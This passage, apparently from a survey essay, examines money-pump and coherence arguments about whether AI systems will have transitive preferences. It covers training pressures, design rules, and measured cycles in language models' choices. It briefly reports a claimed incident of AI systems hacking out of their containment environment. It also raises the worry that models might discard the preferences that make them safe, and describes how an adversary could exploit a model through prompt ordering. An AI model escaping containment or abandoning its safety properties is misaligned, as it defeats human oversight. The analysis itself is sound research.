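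### From what is rational to what will happen

Elliott Thornley points out that philosophers usually use money pumps to argue that rationality requires an agent to obey an axiom, whereas writers on AI use them to argue that capable systems will obey it. A money pump may show that a preference is irrational without giving us reason to expect that a machine will lack that preference.

Gustafsson's principle that there is no "rational luck" implies that whether a candidate works for a scheming dean makes no difference to the rationality of his preferences. It does matter a great deal for predicting whether those preferences will change. A candidate with an honest dean never loses money through his cyclic preferences, so neither he nor anyone responsible for him has learned of a reason to change them.

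Predictions about AI also justify different assumptions about what the agent knows. Philosophers assume that the agent knows every offer in advance, because otherwise its loss might be due to ignorance. But a program that trades with strangers often won't know their next offer, and its developers will care about the loss whatever the cause. The standard pump is therefore a real danger to such a program, even though an agent that knows the offers can escape it by backward induction.

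Thornley had argued that the undecided candidate, who has a gap between A and C, would foresee the penny pump and avoid it. But in the same exchange, he said he had become less convinced that we should assume such foresight when we predict the behaviour of advanced AI. He allowed that, without it, there may be some reason to expect advanced systems to have transitive preferences.

### What would remove a cycle

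Bales describes three pressures that could make AI systems less exploitable. Developers work to make their systems more competent, they keep and improve the most capable ones, and they increasingly use AI to do some of this work. If exploitability makes a system less competent, all three pressures should reduce it.

The most direct pressure against intransitive preferences comes from *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries actions and training strengthens those that lead to higher scores. A defender of Yudkowsky's argument wrote in 2026 that strategies that go in circles will score badly in almost any such training. The same writer thinks evolution did something similar to animals, which mostly behave as if they ranked the things they want.

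Suppose developers train a program that starts with the candidate's preferences, and score it by the contract it ends up with, minus any payments. In the standard pump, it ends up back at A with $60 less, which lowers its score. Training will then favour any change that prevents this. The program might stop preferring C to A, but it might also learn to refuse the third trade, or to refuse whenever three offers come in that order. Either habit would stop the losses in training, but the program's three preferences would still form a cycle.

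The score may do more to remove the cycle than the pump does. If each contract gets a numerical score, the scores rank the contracts transitively, and training pushes the program's choices towards that ranking. This would happen even if no one offered the program a circular series of trades. But it applies only to the options the score covers, and only to the extent that the program's choices affect the score.

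Outside training, an AI system faces no pressure to remove a cycle from its preferences until the cycle causes a loss. Bales notes that a system gains nothing from being immune to exploitation that never happens. To exploit the system, someone has to know about its preferences, want to take advantage of them, and have the right things to trade. If the cycle involves a rare mineral, for instance, only someone with access to the mineral can profit. Some cycles cause losses without an exploiter, as in the taxi example, but these losses give a system a reason to remove only the cycles that its surroundings happen to trigger.

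Bales notes that machines may be more exposed than people in one respect, because an adversary might get hold of a system's code. An adversary with a working copy could test it on thousands of combinations of options, find a cycle, and then approach the original, whereas the job candidate's dean has to learn about his preferences by talking to him.

Even a system with no cycles in its preferences could be exploited in most of the ways people actually exploit each other. These include fraud, threats and the use of better information, such as a dean's advance knowledge of a salary cut. Developers with limited time might therefore protect their program better by teaching it about university finances than by checking its preferences for cycles.

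Bales also gives examples of successful institutions that remain exploitable. Many company boards decide by majority vote, although this can produce cycles. Companies face strong competition, so either the cycles rarely do them much harm or majority voting has benefits that outweigh the harm. He does not claim that this proves much about AI. The comparison is loose, since a board can usually control which proposals come to a vote and in what order. But it shows that competition can leave a voting method that allows cycles in place for a very long time.

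He also suggests that intelligence may make cycles more likely. Researchers have observed that many animals come closer than humans to satisfying the axioms of expected utility theory. A more intelligent agent notices more differences between options, which gives it more ways to be inconsistent. Evidence from language models currently points the other way. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), the probability of a cycle on a set of Quora questions fell with capability across 20 models (a correlation of −0.67), although the trend was weaker without the models that strongly favoured one position.

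Perfect consistency also takes more computation than any machine can perform. Arbital acknowledges that considering every possibility in a complicated problem takes too much computation. Yudkowsky answers that if a powerful machine goes in circles only in ways too complicated for us to notice, it will still look consistent to us, and we may as well treat it as if it were. This is reasonable advice for a human observer, but another machine that could find the circles could still exploit them.

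These considerations leave only the weaker claim that AI systems are under pressure to become consistent. Katja Grace (2021) takes this view in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, and does not treat it as proven that systems will be consistent. Bales similarly thinks exploitation is likely to push AI systems towards behaving like expected utility maximisers, especially in situations they often meet and where someone is likely to exploit them. This is plausible, but it means that a capable system could be consistent about the things it deals with every day and still have cyclic preferences among options it has never had to compare.

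### Whether a machine would remove its own cycles

Early versions of the argument relied more on machines changing themselves than on training. A program can alter its own code more easily than a person can alter their brain, and a program that understood money pumps might remove the cycles in its preferences before anyone exploited them. But Bales is unsure that we should expect this, and he points out that removing a cycle has a downside by the agent's own standards.

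An agent with the candidate's preferences has to give up one of them to avoid exploitation. Suppose it builds a successor that prefers contract A to contract C. The successor will pay to get A instead of C, even though its builder prefers C. The builder would be protecting its successor from exploitation by making it pursue something the builder doesn't want.

The size of this cost depends on how often exploiters appear. With his threshold at $750, the candidate would pay up to $250 to move from A to C. A successor would therefore lose something worth $250 by the candidate's present preferences each time it turned down a genuine offer of C. The Upfront Money Pump costs him $20, so he would need to expect about 13 such pumps for every genuine offer of C before removing the preference was worthwhile. An exploiter who knew his preferences well could charge almost $250, in which case slightly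 more than one pump per genuine offer would be enough.

In the online debate about Thornley's claims, one participant suggested another way for an agent to remove the conflict. A money pump works only because the agent also prefers not to waste money, so an agent that cares more about its cyclic preferences could keep them and stop minding the payments. Another participant replied with the example of an agent that has cyclic preferences about being near apples, bananas and carrots. If it found all three in one room, it might walk between them forever. It could decide that it enjoyed the walking, but it would still use up its time and energy, and would be less able to compete for other agents' resources.

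This reply gives a better reason than self-correction does to expect fewer cycles among powerful systems. Agents that waste large amounts of resources tend to end up with less influence than those that don't, whether or not they agree that their cycles are mistakes. But a cycle that costs $20 every few years would make almost no difference to an agent's influence.

In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) asked language models whether they wanted to remove cycles from their preferences. They described a state of Dominion, a card game in which players choose cards to add to their decks, and had GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 choose the more valuable card from every pair in a set of six. They repeated this with 50 random sets and searched the answers for cycles. When they found one, they asked the model whether it wanted to change its preferences to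 remove it. They worded this question in six ways, three of which asked whether the model wanted to keep the cycle.

GPT-4 had far fewer preference cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo. Unlike GPT-3.5-turbo, it also chose to remove them every time, with all six wordings. Both models seemed to understand the game well enough for their answers to be meaningful. When one card was simply better than another, such as Gold compared with Silver, GPT-4 chose correctly in all 400 trials and GPT-3.5-turbo in 389.

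Lucassen and colleagues were interested in *reflective stability*, meaning whether a system would preserve a given property if it could modify itself. They worry that a capable model might examine the preferences that make it safe and discard them, just as GPT-4 chose to discard its cycles. They call their results very preliminary, and both models are now several generations old.

The experiment is also weak evidence that a machine would change itself. GPT-4 only had to say that it wanted the cycle removed, and its training data presumably included many texts that describe such cycles as mistakes. One of Tversky's participants reacted similarly when he saw his own intransitive choices. GPT-4 also didn't have to say which of its comparisons it would give up, though removing the cycle would mean sacrificing at least one.

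### Memory and commitment as design choices

Even if advanced AI avoids exploitation, it might not have transitive preferences. Gustafsson doubts that a person can make himself unable to accept C just by planning to refuse it. But a programmer can make an artificial agent unable to accept C with one line of code that rejects the offer. Rabinowicz defended the resolute agent, which keeps to its plan, by saying that it "is not a robot", but a robot that kept to its plan would avoid exploitation just as well.

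Philosophers object that it is irrational to refuse C while preferring it to A, or to let past offers affect a choice. Developers who only want to protect their program's money can ignore this objection and treat Decision-Tree Separability as an optional design choice.

Suppose a program has the candidate's cyclic preferences and follows one additional rule, but otherwise uses backward induction. The table shows what it ends up with in each pump under four rules. The standard pump here is the version with one payment, and the program starts with A.

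| Built-in rule | Standard pump | Repeated offers | Upfront Money Pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never trade or pay | A | A | A |
| Never pay for what it could have kept for free | A | B | B |
| Never choose anything worse than an option it has turned down | C | C | A |
| Choose a plan at the start and keep to it | A, B or C | A, B or C | A, B or C |

The program never pays the dean under any of these rules, but each rule has a drawback. A program that never trades would also refuse C if the dean offered it for free and made no other offers. By its own preferences, it would give up something worth $250 to avoid a possible loss of $20.

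A rule against paying for what the program could have kept can leave it worse off than paying would, even though the rule seems more sensible. In the repeated offers, the program correctly predicts that it will refuse A− once it has B. Whatever it answers to the first offer, it will end up with B, although it prefers both A and A− to B. The rule saves it $20, but it would give up almost $250 to have A instead of B.

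Thornley proposes that agents with gaps in their preferences never choose an option worse than one they have turned down. This rule also protects a program with cyclic preferences in the Upfront Money Pump. After refusing to pay, the program may not take B, because it turned down A−, which it prefers to B. After refusing B, it may not take C, because it prefers B to C. It therefore keeps A, although it prefers C.

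But when preferences form a cycle, this rule can forbid every available option. Suppose that in the repeated offers the program swaps A for C and then turns down B. When the dean offers B again, the program may not take it, because it gave up A, which it prefers to B. It may not keep C either, because it has turned down B, which it prefers to C. The table assumes that the program then keeps what it has, but a developer would have to add this instruction. The longer the program ran, the more options it would have turned down, and the more often it would need this instruction.

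Keeping to a plan avoids this problem, but the program has to know which offers are coming. It also needs a way to choose a plan when its preferences among the outcomes form a cycle, though a developer could choose for it. A program that rigidly planned to keep A would lose out if the dean unexpectedly offered a full professorship at $6,000, because it would refuse that too. A more flexible program could reconsider when it got an unforeseen offer, but the dean could then try to present an ordinary swap as something new.

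Rules that depend on memory also require a complete record. If the program runs as several copies that trade for the same owner but don't share records, the dean can make each swap with a different copy. Each copy will make one trade that it prefers, and none will have a record showing that the owner started with A.

So an AI system does not need transitive preferences to avoid these pumps. A developer may still prefer to remove the cycle, because a program that ranks A above B and B above C keeps A in all three pumps without any of these rules. Which solution is better depends on whether users care about the preferences that form the cycle. If they prefer C to A when those are the only two contracts, a program without that preference serves them worse.

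### The dispute over coherence theorems

Yudkowsky says that a large family of *coherence theorems* links exploitation to expected utility. Thornley replies that no such theorems exist, meaning that no theorem shows that every agent will be liable to pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility. The best-known theorems about expected utility, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, show that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms behaves as if it maximised expected utility, but they are not about exploitation. Dutch book theorems do concern sure losses, but they restrict an agent's probabilities, not its preferences.

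The *complete class theorem* comes closest. It concerns policies, which specify what an agent will do after each observation it might make. According to the theorem, a policy maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to all circumstances if and only if no other policy does at least as well in every circumstance and better in some. Thornley objects that the theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences.

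A critic proposed using money pumps to supply the missing assumptions. If an agent's preferences are cyclic, the critic would charge it a penny for each trade round the cycle. If its preferences have a gap between two options, the critic would swap them in whichever direction helped to complete a pump, and the agent would have no reason to object. The critic argued that this, together with the complete class theorem, gives at least one coherence theorem.

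Thornley answered that the first pump establishes only acyclicity, and that an agent with gaps can protect itself by remembering what it has turned down. The critic compared such an agent to a rock, which nobody can exploit because it doesn't want anything, and asked for an example of a powerful agent that avoids dominated strategies but does not act like an expected utility maximiser. Thornley replied that we could represent a rock as indifferent between all options, in which case its preferences are complete. His own example was an arbitrarily powerful agent that prefers A to A− but has a gap between each of these and some third option. The critic asked what this agent would do differently. This is a fair question, since an agent with a single gap may behave almost exactly like one with a complete ranking. Thornley's best answer is that an agent can have many gaps, and may then behave very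 differently.

Another participant proved a simple theorem that does derive something from the absence of money pumps. Let *m*(X, Y) be the most an agent would pay to switch from X to Y, with a negative number if someone would have to pay the agent. Suppose that no series of switches back to the starting point has a positive total. Then for any three options:

If *m*(X, Y) > 0 and *m*(Y, Z) > 0, then *m*(Z, X) < 0.

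The amounts an agent would pay for the three switches must not add up to more than zero, or an exploiter could collect the total. The candidate would pay up to about $250 for each of the switches from A to C, from C to B and from B to A, so his total is about $750 and he violates this condition. The theorem also covers the indifferent candidate, who would pay to switch from C to B and from B to A and would then switch from A to C for nothing.

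The theorem doesn't cover the undecided candidate, because it assumes that the agent has an exact price for every switch, and he has none for the switch between A and C. It also assumes that the agent makes each trade at its price without considering later trades, and that its prices never change. The participant who proved it acknowledged that completeness and fixed prices are built into the definition of *m*, and that there may be nobody to run the pump. The theorem is valid, but it applies to a myopic trader, and the difficult cases in the literature concern agents that look ahead.

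Some of the disagreement is about words, since Thornley counts something as a coherence theorem only if it leads all the way to expected utility. He also claims less than his slogan suggests. When someone argued that an attempt to create the most powerful agent possible would probably produce something close to an expected utility maximiser, he said this could well be right. He mainly disputes the further claim that if developers created a powerful agent of another kind, money pumps would make it likely to turn into an expected utility maximiser later. The designs in the table support him, because an agent that can already avoid losses reliably does not need to change its preferences to avoid them.

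### What a transitive ranking leaves open

The AI researcher Rohin Shah argues in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that even if we knew an advanced AI system would behave as if it maximised expected utility, we could not infer from that alone whether it pursues goals in the world. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to the exact history in which the system does what it in fact does and 0 to every other history.

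The same method makes the candidate's trades look consistent. We can say that he values C after the first trade more than A after the first trade, B after the second more than C after the second, and A after the third more than B after the third. These are six different outcomes, so his preferences among them contain no cycle, and the $60 he lost is what he paid for the history he wanted. Gustafsson blocks such descriptions by limiting what a rational agent may care about, but this limit doesn't help us predict what a machine will care about.

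Shah notes that without uncertainty, the theorem behind expected utility amounts to little more than transitivity. He doubts that anyone could infer from transitivity alone that AI will be dangerous. A chess program that ranks a win above a draw and a draw above a loss has transitive preferences, but this does not tell us whether it would try to take over more computers to improve its play.

Transitivity does narrow down a program's possible preferences if we decide in advance what the options are. Suppose the options are contracts, and the program strictly prefers one contract in every pair. With three contracts, there are eight possible combinations of preferences, of which six are transitive and two are cycles. With ten, there are about 35 trillion combinations, and only 3,628,800 are transitive. Transitivity then rules out almost all the combinations, but each contract still ranks first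 in a tenth of those that remain.

*Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises Shah's reasoning in two premises: every behaviour maximises some utility function, and not every behaviour is goal-directed. It accepts this reasoning as technically sound but argues that he has missed an important connection between the two. Most of his other critics try to make the connection by restricting what the utility function can depend on.

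One possible restriction is that the agent values some resource, such as money or energy, only as a means. Losing it for nothing is then a waste whatever else the agent wants, and we can't excuse the candidate's three trades by saying he wanted to be $60 poorer. Bales suggests that we might also expect the utility functions of AI systems to be fairly simple, or study current systems for clues about what later ones will value. A function that gives a special value to each contract after each trade is not simple, and a training process is unlikely to produce it without a reason.

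The defender of Yudkowsky who wrote in 2026 thinks training already provides the restriction. A system could in theory greatly value histories in which it trades in circles, but reinforcement learning scores later results, so it would eliminate such a preference. The writer's example is an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which AI systems hacked their way out of the environment meant to contain them. The writer argues that systems with arbitrary preferences about each small decision would have been too inconsistent to do this.

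The example suggests that current systems can pursue a result without undoing their own work. It is weaker evidence that their preferences are transitive in general, because an agent can pursue one target efficiently and still have cyclic preferences among three other outcomes that it never had to compare during the task.

Another participant replied that the defence depends on the claim that the agent's preferences are about future outcomes, which Yudkowsky's original argument left out. There may be good reasons to believe this claim, including the growing use of training that rewards a system when an automatic check confirms its result. This participant strongly expects the preferences of powerful AI to be almost entirely about outcomes, but thinks that nobody has proved they must be, and that the possibility of other preferences could be important for making AI safe.

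Shah largely agrees. He thinks developers are likely to build systems that pursue goals, and progress in reinforcement learning has made him think this more likely than he did when he wrote his post. But he objects to deriving this prediction from theorems about consistent preferences, because the evidence for it comes from how people train these systems.

He has also accepted that expected utility theory is no longer empty if we know what a system would do in situations that never arise. We could then ask what the candidate would choose at a single moment if he had only A and B, only B and C, or only C and A. If his choices form a cycle, we can't remove it by giving each contract a different value after each trade, because all three choices belong to the same moment. We can only estimate a person's dispositions from choices made one after another, but we can start three identical copies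 of a program from the same state and give each a different pair.

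## What it means for a language model's choices to cycle

If someone asks a language model to choose between contracts A and B in a hundred separate conversations, it might choose A 70 times and B 30 times. The model produces text one *token* (a word or part of one) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software that runs it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The ordinary definition of transitivity doesn't fit the model, because it assumes that an agent either ranks A at least as high as B or does not.

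People's choices also vary, so psychologists have defined transitivity for choice probabilities. Researchers have to estimate a person's probabilities from repeated choices, but they can often read a model's directly. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2026) labels two options and compares the probabilities that a model gives to each label as its first token.

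### Transitivity for probabilities

Let P(A over B) be the probability that the model chooses A when it can choose only A or B. Researchers use three main conditions, each of which has to hold whichever options we call A, B and C:

- *Weak stochastic transitivity:* if P(A over B) and P(B over C) are both at least 1/2, then P(A over C) is at least 1/2.
- *Strong stochastic transitivity:* if P(A over B) and P(B over C) are both at least 1/2, then P(A over C) is at least as high as the larger of them.
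- *The triangle inequality:* P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

Weak stochastic transitivity holds exactly when we can give each option a number so that the model chooses X over Y at least half the time if and only if X's number is at least as high as Y's. The triangle inequality comes from assuming instead that the model draws a complete ranking at random and answers according to it. Any ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C. If we count 1 for each comparison that a ranking agrees with and 0 otherwise, the left-hand side of the inequality is therefore at most 1 for any single ranking, and averaging over rankings can't raise it above 1. With up to five options, choice probabilities that satisfy the inequality for every triple always fit some probability distribution over rankings. With six or more, the probabilities must also meet further conditions to guarantee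 a fit.

| P(A over B) | P(B over C) | P(A over C) | Weak | Strong | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The bottom row describes the job candidate, who always chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. The fourth row comes from *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026), and the third adapts another example from that paper. These two rows show that weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality can each hold while the other fails. In the third row, the model always chooses A over B and B over C. If it drew a transitive ranking each time, that ranking would have to be ABC and it would never choose C over A, but it does so 40 percent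 of the time. In the fourth row, the majority choices form a cycle, but the model may have followed a transitive ranking every time it answered.

A model can also appear transitive by chance if a researcher samples too few answers. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) proposes a test that assumes the choices are not transitive, so rejecting that assumption is evidence that they are.

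### Softmax sampling

To get its probabilities, a model computes a score for every token and converts the scores with a formula called *softmax*. If u(X) is the score of token X, then:

P(X) = e^(u(X)/τ) / Σ e^(u(Y)/τ)

The sum runs over all tokens Y. The *temperature* τ is a setting that makes the choice more random as it rises. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that this rule is a *random-utility model*, which means that it gives the same probabilities as adding random noise to each score and choosing the highest total. The noise is τ·ε(X), where the values of ε are independent draws from a standard Gumbel distribution. If ε has that distribution, e^(−ε) behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens at random once a minute on average. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) uses this fact, which gives a short proof:

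- Choosing the highest u(X) + τ·ε(X) is the same as choosing the lowest e^(−u(X)/τ) · e^(−ε(X)).
- That quantity is the waiting time for an event with an average rate of e^(u(X)/τ) a minute.
- When several such events are independent, the chance that a particular one happens first is its share of the total rate, which is the softmax formula.

Suppose each contract has a fixed score, with A at 2, B at 1 and C at 0, and the temperature is 1. With two options, the choice probabilities depend only on the gap between their scores. The model chooses A over B and B over C with probability 0.73 each, and A over C, where the gap is larger, with probability 0.88. Strong stochastic transitivity always holds in such a model, because the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) makes the same point about any chooser whose probabilities depend only on where the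 options lie on one scale.

A language model scores tokens in a particular prompt, and the score of the token that stands for A may change when the alternative is C instead of B, or when the wording changes. Buchanan and Foster point out that the ranking within a single prompt is transitive by construction, so transitivity needs to be tested across prompts. In their tests with investment portfolios, the rankings were almost always transitive, but moving an option or adding a clearly worse one could change the scores.

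Suppose A scores 1 more than B in one prompt, B scores 1 more than C in another, and C scores 1 more than A in a third. At temperature 1, the model picks the higher-scoring option in each prompt with probability 0.73, so its more likely choices cycle. These probabilities also violate the triangle inequality, since 0.73 + 0.73 − 0.27 is 1.19, which is above the limit of 1. Raising the temperature to 2 lowers each probability to 0.62, and the model then satisfies the inequality even though its more likely choices still cycle. Song and colleagues found that more of their models' choices were consistent with a random draw of rankings at higher temperatures, which they attribute to the choices becoming closer to coin flips.

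### Three rankings drawn at random

Suppose a model picks one of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB at random, with equal probability, like the job candidate whose ranking changed from day to day. It then chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with probability 2/3, so its majority preferences cycle. The triangle inequality still holds, because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 equals 1, the maximum it allows.

Whether the dean can pump this model depends on how long a ranking lasts. Suppose the model starts with A and considers each of the standard pump's offers on its own, that a refusal ends the offers, and that the payments are too small to change any of its rankings. If it keeps one ranking throughout the conversation, it never completes the round:

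| Ranking | C for A | B for C | A for B | Ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | Refuses | – | – | A |
| BCA | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses | B |
| CAB | Accepts | Refuses | – | C |

If the model draws a new ranking at each offer, it accepts each offer with probability 2/3. It then accepts all three offers in 8/27 of cases, about 30 percent, and in those cases it has paid to get back the contract it started with.

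A model can complete a round by chance even if its majority preferences don't cycle. If we ignore the payments, the model with fixed scores of 2, 1 and 0 would accept C for A with probability 0.12 and each of the other two trades with probability 0.73, so it would complete the round about 6 percent of the time. Any model with fixed scores is equally likely to complete the round in either direction, because the score differences around the cycle sum to zero. The model with three rankings completes the reverse round in only 1/27 of cases. A large difference between the two directions is therefore evidence that fixed scores with independent noise do not explain the choices.

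The text of a conversation can preserve a language model's ranking of options from one choice to the next. For example, it may contain an instruction to advise someone who cares mostly about rank, or earlier choices that the model then follows. The random draws do not preserve a ranking, because the model's software makes a new draw for every token.

### Several latent rankings

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether a mixture of rankings could explain the choices of seven models whose weights are public. They used four tasks with 50 items each. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which city had more people, which isotope had the longer half-life, and which person a runaway car should hit. The car dilemmas came from the Moral Machine experiment. Each model compared all 1,225 pairs in a task,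 with four versions of the instructions and the items in both orders.

Chawla and colleagues first tested whether a single scale with independent noise could produce the results, which would require strong stochastic transitivity. They rejected this explanation for nearly every combination of model and task, and the violations remained when they analysed one wording and one order at a time. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

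They then fitted a mixture of up to five components, each with its own score for every item. At every comparison, the mixture draws one component, which chooses either by coin flip or by softmax over its scores. They measured how many components matter by calculating an effective number, which is 1 if a single component has all the weight and 3 if three share it equally.

| Task | Lowest effective number | Highest effective number | Models with about one component |
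|---|---|---|---|
| Car dilemmas | 1.00 | 4.89 | 1 of 7 |
| Half-lives | 1.00 | 4.48 | 3 of 7 |
| City populations | 1.00 | 4.86 | 3 of 7 |
| Jokes | 1.00 | 3.49 | 2 of 7 |

Human answers to the car dilemmas gave an effective number of 2.57. To test whether the extra components were just fitting noise, Chawla and colleagues held back all the comparisons for a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. In most cases the mixture predicted at least as well as a single scale. The gains were largest for half-lives and car dilemmas, and small or absent for city populations and jokes.

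This is good evidence that one scale is too simple, but weaker evidence that each component is a real point of view. The fit had more than one component in 19 of the 28 combinations. In the other nine it had about one, which leaves most of the violations unexplained. The method also became less reliable with five components when Chawla and colleagues tested it on artificial data, so the figures close to five are uncertain. Some components are probably mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third by population in two components and 41st in its main one, though Denver is 19th among US cities.

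Only 13 of the 60 sets of moral choices that Wasson and colleagues collected could be explained by rankings drawn at random. When they averaged the choices across scenarios and both orders of the options, four of their five models did fit that explanation. This calls for caution, because averaging can make choices look like a mixture of rankings. Chawla and colleagues' mixture also doesn't account separately for the order of the options.

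The fitted model draws a component for each comparison, as in the 8/27 case. But Chawla and colleagues did not offer a series of trades, so their results don't show whether a model would stick to one component throughout a conversation.

### Exploiting the order of the options

A model that favours whichever option comes first can lose money even if its choices contain no stable cycle. Suppose A scores 0.4, B scores 0.2 and C scores 0, the option listed first gets an extra 1, and the model always picks the option with the higher total. Its choices are then transitive whether the prompt lists the options alphabetically or in reverse. If the prompt lists them alphabetically, the model chooses A over B, B over C, and A over C. If the prompt lists them in reverse, it chooses C over B, B over A, and C over A.

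Averaged over the two orders at a temperature of 1, the model chooses A over B 54 percent of the time, B over C 54 percent, and A over C 58 percent. These figures satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, so averaging does not reveal a problem either.

But if the dean writes the prompts, he can always put the contract he is selling at the top of the list. Suppose each trade costs $20, which lowers the score for accepting by 0.1.

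| Listed first | Listed second | Score gap | Chance of accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| C for $20 | Keep A | 1 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.5 | 62% |
| B for $20 | Keep C | 1 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 1.1 | 75% |
| A for $20 | Keep B | 1 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 1.1 | 75% |

The model accepts all three offers about 35 percent of the time, or every time if it always picks the option with the higher score. After accepting all three, it has A again and $60 less. The cycle exists only because the dean changes the order to suit each sale, so a study that used one fixed order, or averaged over both orders, would miss it.

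A developer could protect the model by asking about each trade in both orders and accepting the trade only if the model chooses the new contract both times. In this example, a model that always picks the higher score would then keep A. But it would also refuse some improvements, such as a free swap from C to A, because the difference between those contracts is smaller than the effect of their order.

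### Goldstein's argument

The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that cycles are unavoidable for any system that works by predicting the next word. He assumes that an ideally rational model has *semantic coherence*, meaning that its answers to different questions reflect a single assignment of probabilities to what the sentences mean. He also assumes that the model remains uncertain about preferences, assigning some probability to each of several rankings.

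Goldstein gives an example in which a model assigns a probability of 0.4 to the ranking ABC and 0.2 each to BCA, CAB and CBA:

- A is above B in ABC and CAB, which have a total probability of 0.6.
- B is above C in ABC and BCA, also 0.6.
- C is above A in BCA, CAB and CBA, also 0.6.

If the model always gives its most probable answer, it will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A every time. If asked whether it would pay a small amount to swap B for A, C for B, and A for C, it will agree to all three. Goldstein thinks this happens because choosing the most probable description of an action is a different task from choosing the action with the highest expected value. An agent that chose by expected value would give each action a single value, and those values would put the actions in order.

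Goldstein expects the uncertainty to remain however large models become. Their training text contains conflicting opinions, and a model predicts it best by giving several answers some probability. He also thinks training for accuracy favours semantic coherence, because people who accept a claim usually accept what follows from it. A model could avoid the cycle by basing its answer about A and C on its answers about the other two pairs, but he thinks this would make it worse at predicting text.

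The example shows that such a model *can* have cyclic preferences, but not that it must. Take the softmax model with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Its choices are the same as if it drew the six possible rankings with these probabilities:

| ABC | BAC | ACB | CAB | BCA | CBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The model is uncertain, since every ranking has a probability below one half, and its answers all reflect the same underlying probabilities. Yet its most probable answers are A over B, B over C, and A over C. It therefore satisfies both of Goldstein's assumptions without cycling, and with fixed scores the same would be true for any number of options. Goldstein mentions this kind of choice rule in a note but leaves it for future work. He also accepts that how often models cycle may depend on whether their possible rankings largely agree.

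He also overstates how much sampling worsens the problem, claiming that a model that samples its answers can be pumped as soon as it gives some probability to two rankings. Two rankings are enough only if they differ in the right way. A model that sometimes draws ABC and sometimes BCA can choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. But a model that draws only ABC or ACB will always choose A over B and A over C, so its choices among the three can never cycle.

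### Agents that reason before they choose

Goldstein sets aside the training that developers add after a model has learned to predict text, because the model still outputs words according to their probabilities. That is true, but he expects lasting uncertainty because the model has to predict what many different people would write. Further training can reward one answer and make the others very unlikely. Buchanan and Foster trained a model to choose portfolios according to a particular attitude to risk, and its choices matched the target closely. This shows that predicting words doesn't prevent a model from following a utility function over some range of choices, though it doesn't show that training would make a model consistent about everything.

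Suppose a model writes out its reasons before choosing a contract and decides that each step in rank above assistant professor is worth $600. It then values A at $6,200, B at $6,100 and C at $6,000, and the arithmetic determines its choice. The uncertainty is now in the reasoning, because in another conversation the model might value each step at $450, which would reverse the ranking. If it picked one of these two figures afresh at each offer, with equal probability, it would accept all three trades in the standard pump one time in eight. But it would never complete a round if it used the same figure throughout.

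Reasoning doesn't guarantee that a model will do this. In Chawla and colleagues' sample, DeepSeek-R1 14B, one of the models that reason before they answer, had the highest effective number of rankings on the car dilemmas. The models were fairly small, however, with at most 35 billion parameters. Wasson and colleagues turned reasoning off to read the first token's probabilities, and they say it is an open question whether deliberation makes choices more transitive.

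### Which agent has the cycle

Goldstein's argument applies most clearly when the model gets each question in a new conversation. Within one conversation, the model receives its earlier answers along with the next question, so after choosing A over B and B over C, it could use those answers to choose A over C. He therefore distinguishes *the agent of the model*, which would have the same preferences in every conversation, from *the agent of the context*, which exists only within one. The agent of the context might have coherent preferences even if the agent of the model does not. Goldstein compares an agent of the context to a resolute chooser, who refuses a trade to stay consistent with an earlier decision.

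A model that can see its earlier answers may still use them badly. When Song and colleagues gave twelve models a record of their ten most recent choices between gambles, all twelve satisfied weak stochastic transitivity less often than they did without it. The researchers did not ask the models to be consistent, and they read each choice from the first token, before any reasoning. Their result therefore suggests only that memory by itself may not help, and a model that compared its past choices before answering might do better.

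Distinguishing the two kinds of agent does not remove every cycle either. Suppose we copy a conversation before the model has made any choices, and ask each of three copies about a different pair of contracts. In Goldstein's example, a model that always gives its most probable answer would choose A over B in one copy, B over C in another, and C over A in the third. The copies were identical until we asked, so the agent of that context already had cyclic preferences, in the sense of dispositions to choose. Its later answers could stop it from acting on all three preferences, but it would still have had them at the start.

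Whether anyone loses money depends on who owns the contracts. If the model trades for the same person in three conversations that don't share records, that person can still lose $60, whether we count one agent or three. If it trades for a different person in each conversation, each person pays $20 for a contract the model ranked higher, and nobody pays to get back the contract they started with.

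Goldstein suggests that people might use money pumps to take resources from dangerous AI systems, and that keeping conversations short could make this easier. The plan would work only if the system received the offers separately and nothing checked its trades against a shared record. A system that controlled enough money to be dangerous would have a strong reason to keep such a record, and an ordinary accounting program could keep one.

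## What experiments find about cycles in language models

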